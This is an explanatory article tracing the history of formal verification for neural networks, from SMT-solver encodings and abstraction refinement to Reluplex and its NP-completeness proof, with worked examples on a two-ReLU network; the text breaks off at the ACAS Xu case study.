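# How neural network verification developed: from SMT solvers to abstract interpretation to provably robust training

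## What it means to verify a neural network

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network behaves correctly for every input in a given set. Testing usually can't establish this, because the set holds far more inputs than anyone could run. The field grew out of program verification and borrowed its tools, including logic solvers, which search for values that satisfy a formula, and abstract interpretation, a technique from the 1970s for analysing a program on whole sets of values at once. Researchers first applied these tools to neural networks around 2010. Later they also began training networks in ways that make them easier to verify.

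Much of the work concerns image classifiers because they have a weakness that testing handles badly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. One network for photographs labelled a series of slightly altered pictures as ostriches. They called such inputs adversarial examples.

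Random changes to an image rarely produce adversarial examples. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that they were hardly readable, the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0% because of their direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a fast way to find a harmful direction, now known as the fast gradient sign method. For each pixel, it computes whether a higher or lower value would increase the network's loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce). It then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the loss.

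A successful attack shows that the network is not robust on that image, since anyone can run the network on the altered image and see the wrong label. A failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because attacks are heuristic searches and, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, can miss adversarial examples. Ruling out such examples requires an argument that covers all the permitted changes together.

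### Networks and specifications

The networks in most of this work are feed-forward: numbers enter at one end, pass through a fixed sequence of layers and never loop back. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a vector of learned constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every resulting number. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, layer i computes

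zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where z₀ is the input x and σ is the activation function. The usual choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The last layer of a classifier commonly leaves the ReLU out and gives one score per class. The class with the highest score is the label.

A ReLU has two modes: it passes positive inputs through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If its input stays positive over the whole set of network inputs under study, a verifier can delete the ReLU, and if its input stays negative, the verifier can replace it with zero. Verification is hard because of unstable ReLUs, whose input can take either sign within the set. Once the mode of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a single linear function, which is easy to analyse, but n unstable ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes.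 The general problem is NP-complete, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

What should one prove about such a network? Full correctness is out of reach, because nobody can write down in mathematics what makes a picture a picture of a cat. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, draws the practical conclusion that one should specify narrower properties that a good network ought to have. A specification has two parts: a set X of inputs and a condition that all their outputs must meet, which amounts to a set Y of permitted outputs. The network f satisfies it if

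x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y.

Albarghouthi's smallest example is a function that adds 1 to its input, with the specification that every input of at most 0.1 gives an output of at most 1. The specification is false because x = 0.1 gives an output of 1.1. An input like this, which is in X but whose output is outside Y, is called a counterexample.

For classifiers the standard specification is local robustness. Take an image x₀ with correct label y, and choose a perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed to any single input value. The input set is then

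X = {x : |xⱼ − x₀ⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j},

and the output condition is that the score of y exceeds the score of every other class. Mathematicians call this X the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀. Geometrically it is a box with sides of length 2ε, and every pixel may move at once, each independently of the others. One can also put the condition as a minimisation: find the smallest value that the score of y minus the best rival score takes anywhere in the box. The network is robust at x₀ exactly when that minimum is above zero.

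The box is easy to describe, but it contains too many points to check one by one. For an image of 784 pixels, it has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, about 10²³⁶. Even checking every corner would prove nothing about the interior, because the worst point for a nonlinear network need not lie at a corner.

The property is also local. A proof for one image of a seven covers only the box around that image, not other sevens. Global specifications, which do not start from a sample input, give stronger guarantees, but Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that such specifications are hard to formulate for images, where a single pixel has no clear meaning. They work much better for networks with a few meaningful inputs, such as speeds and distances.

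### Proved, counterexample, unknown

A verifier takes a network and a specification, which consists of a set of inputs X and a set of allowed outputs Y, and returns one of three answers. "Proved" means that every input in X gives an output in Y. "Counterexample" comes with an input in X whose output is outside Y, which the user can confirm by running the network once on that input. "Unknown" means that the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

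A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, treat soundness as a requirement on every formal method, whereas many successful tools for ordinary software give up completeness and accept false alarms, which are warnings about correct programs. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound.

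Incompleteness usually comes from over-approximation. The exact set of outputs that X can produce may have a very complicated shape, so an incomplete verifier computes a simpler, larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set lies inside Y, so does the exact one, and the proof is valid. If part of the larger set falls outside Y, the verifier cannot determine whether that part contains any real outputs, so it returns "unknown". A tighter approximation fails less often but takes longer to compute, and much of the field's history consists of attempts to improve this trade-off.

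The distinction between complete and incomplete verifiers is less sharp in practice, because everyone works with a time limit. A complete verifier that runs out of time returns "unknown", just as an incomplete one can. Kaulen and colleagues, for example, ran a complete verifier with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds per image.

### The images and the radius

Nearly all the experiments use MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that are tiny by the standards of current image models. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Each pixel has three colour values, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

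The usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses all four. The CIFAR-10 radii are fractions of 255 because computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255, about 0.031, lets every value move by up to eight steps. Some papers keep the original scale and write ε = 8 for the same radius. The MNIST radii are far larger. A radius of 0.3 allows changes of about 76 steps, which anyone would notice, but the digits stay legible because of their high contrast. If an attacker can move each pixel by more than 0.5, they can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell the images apart.

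### Adversarial training and three kinds of accuracy

The most influential defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which gives no proof of robustness. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out to choose the network's weights θ to minimise the average, over the training images, of the largest loss that any permitted change δ can cause, or min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so they approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the box of permitted changes around the image, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls any pixel that has left the box back to the edge, and repeats the last two steps. For CIFAR-10, they took seven steps of size 2,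 with a maximum change of ε = 8 per pixel on the scale from 0 to 255, and then updated the weights on the altered image instead of the original. The loss where PGD ends is only a lower bound on the worst loss in the box. The attack ended at very similar losses from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, which suggested that the bound was a good one, but Mądry and colleagues conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist.

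Three figures describe how well the resulting network performs. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images it classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it classifies correctly and for which a given attack finds no adversarial example. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at the stated ε. All three require correct labels because a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier.

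The quantity of real interest is a fourth one, the share of images that the network classifies correctly everywhere in the box. Call it the true robust accuracy. Every image that belongs to this share survives every attack, so accuracy under attack can never fall below it. Every image with a sound proof belongs to it, so certified accuracy can never rise above it. In order of size:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ standard accuracy.

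The gap between the upper bound and the true robust accuracy depends on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a standard accuracy of 87.3%. The same network's accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step gradient sign attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

Published figures have often been too high for this reason. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a standard test, AutoAttack, and ran it on more than 50 models from recent papers. In all but one case they found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was larger than 10%. Sometimes the cause was rounding. If a network's scores are very large, its computed confidence in the right label rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient rounds to 0, so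 PGD has no direction to move in. For one CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein divided all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change any predicted label, and the same attack then found many more adversarial examples. Adversarial training held up better than most defences in such re-testing, but a better attack can only lower the upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, not establish a lower bound.

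Melis and colleagues measured all three accuracies on pairs of networks with the same architecture. In each pair, one network had gone through adversarial training and the other through certified training, whose objective includes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

| Images and radius | Training | Standard | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | adversarial | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0 |
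| MNIST, 0.1 | certified | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | certified | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The two bounds for the certified MNIST network are within 0.02 percentage points of each other, and its true robust accuracy lies between them. For the certified CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the true robust accuracy is between 65.08% and 68.39%. For its adversarially trained counterpart, it is between zero and 72.41%, so that network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can show whether it is.

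The entries "about 0" mean that the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds when Melis and colleagues tried them on each network, not that the networks are fragile. Ten images is a small sample, and a verifier that could handle one image in ten would still fail on all ten about a third of the time. But the gap between these results and 98.53% is too large to be chance. Two networks can behave almost identically in tests and differ greatly in how much anyone can prove about them.

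### A network with two ReLUs

Networks of this size are too large to follow by hand, but a very small one already shows where verification methods differ. It has one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The hidden weights are 1 and −1, the output layer adds the two results, and all the constants are zero. For a positive x, the first ReLU outputs x and the second outputs 0. For a negative x, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, which is positive. Either way, the network's output is the absolute value |x|.

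The test question is whether f(x) is at most 1.5 for all x in [−1, 1]. Here X is the interval [−1, 1], which is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around 0, and Y is the set of numbers up to 1.5. Both ReLUs are unstable because x and −x each take both signs within the interval. The true output range is [0, 1], so the property holds with a margin of 0.5, and a complete verifier will return "proved" given enough time. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" if the range it computes for f extends above 1.5.

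## The first attempts with general-purpose solvers, 2010 to 2016

By 2010 engineers routinely checked hardware and software with programs that could solve logical formulas automatically. The first neural network verifiers translated a network and its specification into such a formula and used one of these programs to solve it.

### How a solver proves a property

A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and looks for values that make the whole formula true. The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual algorithm. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values follow, and guesses again. When two consequences contradict each other, it traces the guesses responsible, adds a clause that rules out that combination, and returns to an earlier guess.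 If it reaches a contradiction that no change of guess can remove, the formula is unsatisfiable.

An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) extends this to formulas that contain arithmetic. Leofante and colleagues give the example

x ≥ y and (y > 0 or x > 0) and y ≤ 0.

The solver first replaces each inequality with a letter, which turns the formula into A and (B or C) and not B. A SAT solver finds that this holds if A and C are true and B is false. A second component, the theory solver, then checks whether any real numbers satisfy x ≥ y, x > 0 and y ≤ 0 together. The numbers x = 1 and y = 0 do, so the formula is satisfiable. If the inequalities had conflicted, the theory solver would have identified which ones, and the SAT solver would have had to look for a different assignment. For linear inequalities the theory solver can use the simplex method, a standard and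 fast algorithm, but simplex only handles constraints that must all hold at once, so the SAT solver has to handle every "or".

To verify a network f, one asks the solver for a counterexample:

x ∈ X and y = f(x) and y ∉ Y.

The formula contains the negated specification. If the solver finds values for x and y that satisfy the formula, then x is an input that violates the specification. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such input exists, and the specification is proved. In Albarghouthi's example, the function adds 1 to its input. The formula "x ≤ 0.1 and y = x + 1 and y > 1" is satisfiable, with x = 0.1 as a counterexample. If the specification permits outputs up to 1.2 instead of 1, the last part becomes y > 1.2, and the formula is unsatisfiable because x ≤ 0.1 forces y ≤ 1.1. The solver has then proved the specification for infinitely many inputs without testing any of them.

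### Pulina and Tacchella's abstraction

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella presented the first verifier of this kind in 2010 at CAV, the main conference on computer-aided verification. A survey they wrote with Leofante and one other author calls it the first work on automated verification of neural networks. The blog post *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* (2016), by an outside reader, similarly calls it the earliest serious attempt with an SMT solver that its author had found.

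Their networks used the sigmoid activation σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Linear arithmetic cannot express this curve, so Pulina and Tacchella replaced it with a piecewise abstraction that linear constraints can describe. A simple abstraction of this kind cuts the input axis into pieces of width p and encloses the curve on each piece in a rectangle. On the piece from 0 to 1, for example, the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to about 0.731, so the abstract neuron may output any value in that range. The abstract network therefore over-approximates the real one, so a proof for it also holds for the real network.

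They gave the resulting formula to HySAT, an existing solver for formulas that mix logic and arithmetic. If HySAT found the formula unsatisfiable, the proof was complete. If it returned a counterexample, they could run the real network on that input to check whether the counterexample was real or spurious, meaning that only the abstract network failed on it.

Suppose a single sigmoid must output at most 0.7 for inputs between 0 and 0.5. With the rectangle above, the solver can return x = 0.5 with an output of 0.72. The real sigmoid gives 0.622 there, so the counterexample is spurious. Halving the width of the piece lowers the top of the rectangle to 0.622, and the solver can then prove the property. Pulina and Tacchella automated this loop of solving, checking and refining, which repeats until it produces either a proof or a real counterexample.

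Any spurious counterexample triggered a finer abstraction, and their refinement did not depend on which one had turned up. Recent verifiers still use the loop but target the refinement better. In *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the solver starts with an approximate description of the network and, after a spurious counterexample, adds exact constraints where that counterexample conflicts with the network's real behaviour.

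Pulina and Tacchella already combined abstraction with solvers, although the usual history of the field puts solvers first and abstraction later. They used abstract interpretation to simplify the network and a solver to search the result, but they had no way to do either at scale.

### A robot arm with three hidden neurons

Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 case study was an industrial robot arm with six joints. Their network took the six joint angles and predicted the position of the device at the end of the arm. The specification required every prediction to stay within a region considered safe. They proved that the network met this specification, which is not guaranteed even if all the training examples lie in the safe region.

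The network had three hidden neurons and was trained on 141 examples. The blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, by the same outside reader, points out two further weaknesses of the case study. Clipping the output would keep it within a given range without any proof. And since the joint angles determine the arm's position, one could calculate it exactly with vectors, without a network.

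Pulina and Tacchella also used the spurious counterexamples to correct the network. A weakness in the abstract network may point to an undetected one in the real network, so they added these inputs to the training data and retrained. The range of outputs moved closer to the safe interval. The method resembles adversarial training, except that the extra inputs came from a verifier and the network had not necessarily got them wrong. It came three years before Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples. Retraining repeatedly was practical for a network that apparently took 0.64 seconds to train, but it would be impractical for one that takes days.

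In a follow-up, *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks* (2012), Pulina and Tacchella compared the leading SMT solvers on problems of this type. They also added a harder robot-arm task, predicting forces and torques from joint positions and velocities, and more interesting specifications, including a local one close to what is now called robustness. The solvers had difficulty with these problems, and the largest networks they could handle had 20 hidden nodes, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017).

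This is partly because the abstraction divides each sigmoid into pieces. If each sigmoid has ten pieces, 20 sigmoids have 10²⁰ combinations, and the solver may have to consider a large share of them. Every refinement adds more pieces, which makes the formula more accurate but harder to solve.

### The ReLU as an "or"

ReLU networks seem to suit solvers better because a ReLU consists of exactly two straight pieces. It needs no abstraction, and so no spurious counterexamples arise. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, write the relation b = ReLU(a) as

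(a < 0 and b = 0) or (a ≥ 0 and b = a).

The rest of the network is already linear. For the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and the property that f(x) is at most 1.5 on [−1, 1], the formula combines −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, one such "or" for each ReLU, and the requirement that the two ReLU outputs add up to more than 1.5. Choosing one side of each "or" leaves a purely linear problem. There are four ways to choose:

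| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| passes its input | gives zero | x > 0, so f(x) = x, which is at most 1 |
| gives zero | passes its input | x < 0, so f(x) = −x, which is at most 1 |
| passes its input | passes its input | x = 0, so f(x) = 0 |
| gives zero | gives zero | x < 0 and x > 0, which is impossible |

None of the four combinations allows an output above 1.5, so the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves the property. This method is complete because it checks every combination without approximation.

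In the worst case, the solver has to solve a separate linear problem for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs in a network with n ReLUs. That is about a million problems for 20 ReLUs, which is manageable, but about 10⁹⁰ for 300. A solver can often avoid most of them because a single contradiction may rule out many combinations, but Katz and colleagues report that the worst case also occurs in practice.

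Katz and colleagues tested four general SMT solvers on two networks of 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. They wrote eight simple queries about whether a given output could reach a given value, and let the solvers run for up to four hours. The answer was always yes, so a solver only had to find one suitable input. CVC4 and Z3 solved none of the eight. Yices solved two in under a minute, and MathSat solved two, taking 2 hours and 43 minutes on the slower one. Katz and colleagues blame these results on the solvers' lack of built-in support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, which is slower than the rounded arithmetic of ordinary numerical software. Their own solver puts off deciding whether each ReLU is active or inactive until it has to. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, describes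 the same difficulty for integer programming solvers, which optimise a linear quantity when some variables must be whole numbers.

### Searching a single linear region

In 2016, before specialised solvers appeared, two groups got results on much larger networks by simplifying the question. Bastani and colleagues wanted to find the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, measured by the largest change to any pixel. Their encoding of the problem is exact, but it contains an "or" for every ReLU. To remove these, they ran the network on the original image, recorded each ReLU's mode, and searched only the inputs that keep every ReLU in the same mode. With the modes fixed, finding the nearest point where another class overtakes the correct one becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which fast solvers exist. To save time, they considered only the class with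 the second-highest score.

The program also added the constraints gradually. It first solved the problem with only the equations, checked which inequalities the solution violated, added those and solved again. This cut the time for an MNIST image from over two minutes to about 1.5 seconds. Each image took 10 to 15 seconds on a 23-layer CIFAR-10 network.

Bastani and colleagues' method was a strong attack, but it could not prove that a network was robust. An adversarial example may lie just outside the region searched, where one ReLU has changed mode, and the search will miss it. The computed distance to the nearest adversarial example can therefore be too large but never too small, whereas a guarantee requires a distance that is never too large.

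The linear program worked well as an attack. On LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, it found adversarial examples within 20 brightness steps (ε of about 0.078) for 7.15% of test images. The optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues found them for 1.32%, and the fast gradient sign method for just one image in 10,000. Bastani and colleagues then retrained LeNet on examples from the method of Szegedy and colleagues, but the network mostly learned to resist that particular attack. That method's figure fell to 0.99%, while the linear program still found adversarial examples for 6.97% of test images.

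### Replacing the region with points

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues aimed to guarantee that their search would find an adversarial example if there was one. They replaced the infinite region around an image with a finite set of points. Starting from the image, their method takes small steps, each of which changes some of the values by a fixed amount, and repeats this from every point it reaches until it leaves the region. If the class never changes, the method reports the image as safe.

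Checking points one step apart is a proof only if no change of class can go undetected between the two ends of a step. Huang and colleagues call such steps minimal and prove that, with minimal steps, checking the points is enough to cover the whole region. They also acknowledge that computing minimal steps is impractical. Instead, they rely on the fact that computers store pixels as whole numbers, so there is no need to check between neighbouring values. But even if each pixel of an MNIST image may change by only one brightness level up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images to check, or about 10³⁷⁴.

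Huang and colleagues therefore narrowed the search. Their tool, DLV, selects the values in a layer that lie furthest from the layer's average, divides them into small groups and searches each group separately, on the assumption that the groups act independently. It can also start at a hidden layer and carry the region and the steps forward from layer to layer. The SMT solver Z3 checks that the steps in each layer are at least as fine as those in the layer before. Enforcing this exactly made the steps so small that the computation became impractical, so Huang and colleagues accepted a match within a chosen precision.

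With these shortcuts, the method could handle much larger networks than Pulina and Tacchella could. Leofante and colleagues report that its CIFAR-10 network had about 1.25 million parameters, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the method also ran on VGG16, a large image classifier. These network sizes are hard to compare with the 20 hidden nodes of 2012, because the solver no longer had to reason about the whole network over the whole region.

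Katz and colleagues object that a "safe" verdict from this method assumes that the chosen points represent the region. That assumption can fail, as it does for the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose the property is that f(x) is at least 0.1 everywhere on [−1, 1], and the method checks the points −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The smallest output at these points is 0.2, so the property appears to hold, but f(0) = 0. For stored images, the gaps between whole-number pixel values would be harmless if the search visited every permitted image, but DLV uses shortcuts because it can't visit them all.

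## Reluplex and the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, 2017

Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", is an SMT solver that extends the simplex algorithm for linear constraints with built-in support for ReLUs. Katz and colleagues at Stanford University presented it in 2017 and used it to prove properties of networks with 300 ReLUs, compared with 20 hidden nodes in 2012. Reluplex covers the whole input set, whereas the methods of 2016 either confined their search to one linear region or replaced the input set with sample points.

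### From simplex to Reluplex

Simplex checks whether a set of linear equations and bounds can all hold at once. It keeps a current value for every variable and corrects these values step by step. The equations express some of the variables, called basic, in terms of the others, called non-basic. The solver changes non-basic variables directly and computes the basic ones from the equations, so the equations always hold and only the bounds can be violated.

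If a non-basic variable is outside its bounds, the solver moves it back inside, which is called an update. If a basic variable is outside its bounds, the solver must first pivot, which means rearranging one equation so that the basic variable and a non-basic one swap roles. The non-basic variable's own bounds must let it move in the direction that brings the basic variable back towards its bounds. If no non-basic variable can do this, the constraints contradict each other. For example, take y = u + v, where u and v are at most 1 and y must be at least 2.5. With u and v both at 1, y is only 2 and neither can rise further, so there is no solution.

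Simplex can't express a ReLU because it isn't a linear function. Katz and colleagues therefore give each ReLU two variables, a backward-facing one for its input from the previous layer and a forward-facing one for its output to the next layer. Simplex treats them as separate variables and gives the forward-facing one a lower bound of zero. Reluplex keeps the rule that connects them, forward = max(0, backward), in a separate list and allows the current values to violate it temporarily.

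Reluplex alternates between fixing bounds and fixing ReLUs. It first runs simplex until every variable is within its bounds, then looks for a ReLU whose two variables don't match and changes one of them. If the backward variable is −2 and the forward variable is 4, it can either set the forward variable to 0 or set the backward variable to 4. If this pushes other variables out of bounds, simplex runs again. Once all the bounds and ReLUs are satisfied at the same time, the current values describe a real run of the network, and the input to that run is a counterexample to the property.

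Such repairs can repeat in an endless cycle. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits the problem in two only when the count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. The backward variable is at least zero in one half and at most zero in the other. The ReLU is linear in both halves and needs no further split, which ensures that the search ends.

In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) draw on this delay to recommend building solvers around the structure of neural networks instead of using general ones as black boxes. The usual encoding turns every ReLU into an "or" before the search begins, and the solver must then treat it as one.

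### Two queries on a small network

Katz and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with one input and two hidden ReLUs, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|. They ask whether an input in [0, 1] can give an output in [0.5, 1]. They describe the output as always equal to the input, which is true only when x is at least zero. This slip doesn't affect the result because the query has no negative inputs.

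Write in₁ and out₁ for the backward and forward variables of the first ReLU, in₂ and out₂ for those of the second, and y for the output. Each equation gets an extra variable that measures its error and must equal zero:

a₁ = in₁ − x, a₂ = in₂ + x, a₃ = y − out₁ − out₂.

At the start these three are the basic variables, and every variable is 0. The only bound violated is y's lower bound of 0.5. Since y is non-basic, Reluplex can raise it to 0.5, but this makes a₃ equal to 0.5 as well. It then pivots, rewriting the third equation as out₁ = y − out₂ − a₃, and sets a₃ back to 0, which raises out₁ to 0.5. All the bounds now hold, but the first ReLU has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5. The table shows the whole search.

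| Step | x | in₁ | out₁ | in₂ | out₂ | y | Remaining violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ out₁ + out₂ |
| Raise out₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | out₁ ≠ ReLU(in₁) |
| Raise in₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | in₁ ≠ x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | in₂ ≠ −x |
| Lower in₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

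The final values match a real run of the network, in which an input of 0.5 gives an output of 0.5. Reluplex needed one ReLU repair and no split.

Reluplex has to split to answer the earlier test question, whether f(x) is at most 1.5 for all x in [−1, 1]. The solver looks for an x in this interval with y at least 1.5. No such x exists, but the linear constraints alone allow x = 0 with both ReLU outputs at 1, which gives y = 2. Repairing one ReLU after another can't produce a solution, so Reluplex eventually splits on one of them, say the first.

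- If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x, which is at most 1. The input of the second is −x, which is at most 0, so the second outputs 0. Then y = x ≤ 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5.
- If x ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0. The input of the second is −x, which lies between 0 and 1, so the second outputs −x. Then y = −x ≤ 1, which is again a contradiction.

Both cases fail, so the property holds. A single split was enough because the sign of x also determined the mode of the second ReLU.

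### Tightening bounds and undoing splits

Reluplex makes deductions of this kind throughout the search. Suppose a basic variable is a sum of terms cⱼxⱼ, and each xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. The smallest value that these bounds allow for the sum is

(sum of cⱼlⱼ over the positive cⱼ) + (sum of cⱼuⱼ over the negative cⱼ),

and exchanging lⱼ and uⱼ gives the largest. If the input of a ReLU is 2u − 3v, with u between 1 and 2 and v between 0 and 0.5, then it is at least 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The ReLU must be active, and Reluplex can drop it from the list without splitting.

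Simplex solvers often use this deduction sparingly because it takes time, but for ReLU networks it was worth the time. Katz and colleagues observed that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to determine the rest. On a network of 300 ReLUs, that leaves at most 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion, instead of 2³⁰⁰. The deduction is a form of interval reasoning, which abstract interpretation also uses, so Reluplex already relied heavily on a technique from that tradition.

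The bounds can also rule out a combination of splits, which is impossible if any variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound. Reluplex then traces which split caused the conflict. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused it, for example, the solver can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once instead of trying both halves of each.

Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors can accumulate over the millions of pivots that a large network can require. It measures the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots and rebuilds the equations from the original ones if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Most of the experiments needed at most two rebuilds. The algorithm is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks and rebuilds increase confidence in the floating-point results without guaranteeing soundness.

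### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verification here means deciding whether any input in a given set leads to an output that violates the specification. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer can be checked quickly given a short piece of evidence, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it efficiently. One can show this by translating a problem already known to be NP-complete into a question about a network.

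The proof uses 3-SAT, which asks whether true-or-false values exist that satisfy a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or negated variables. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, work through an example with three clauses. With the variables renamed, it is

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A network can then compute each part of the formula:

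- "not x" is 1 − x.
- "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
- The final "and" adds up the clauses, so it gives 3 exactly when all three clauses are true.

When B and C are true and A and D are false, every clause gives 1 and the network outputs 3. If C becomes false, the last clause gives 0 and the output falls to 2. A verifier that determines whether the output can ever reach 3 therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

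The difficulty is that a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause gives 1, even if the formula has no solution. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs with an extra piece of network, ReLU(t − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + t) for a very small t, whose output had to lie between 0 and t. But for x = 0.5 this piece gives 0, which is allowed. Sälzer and Lange point out the error and use

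ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

instead. This equals |x − ½| − ½, so it is zero only when x is 0 or 1, and the specification can require it to be zero for every input. Katz and colleagues had also repaired their own version in a follow-up paper.

The theorem is correct, but Sälzer and Lange found a second gap in its original proof, in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. The proof relied on checking a suspected counterexample by running the network on it, which is quick only if the input doesn't need an enormous number of digits, and it gave no limit on that number. Sälzer and Lange instead use the modes of the ReLUs as the evidence. Once these are known, the remaining problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

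It follows that no complete verifier can run in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value. But if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the rest of the network.

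A trained network may be far easier to verify than the networks in the proof, which encode logic puzzles, so the theorem doesn't predict how long a particular network will take. It also doesn't apply to incomplete verifiers. Experiments were needed to show whether Reluplex was fast enough to be useful.

### A 2 GB table and 45 networks

The experiments used networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu belongs to a family of systems meant to succeed the one that large commercial aircraft must now carry. It tells the aircraft whether to turn, and the original design looked up this advice in a table of more than 2 GB. The developers worried that the table needed too much memory for certified aircraft hardware.

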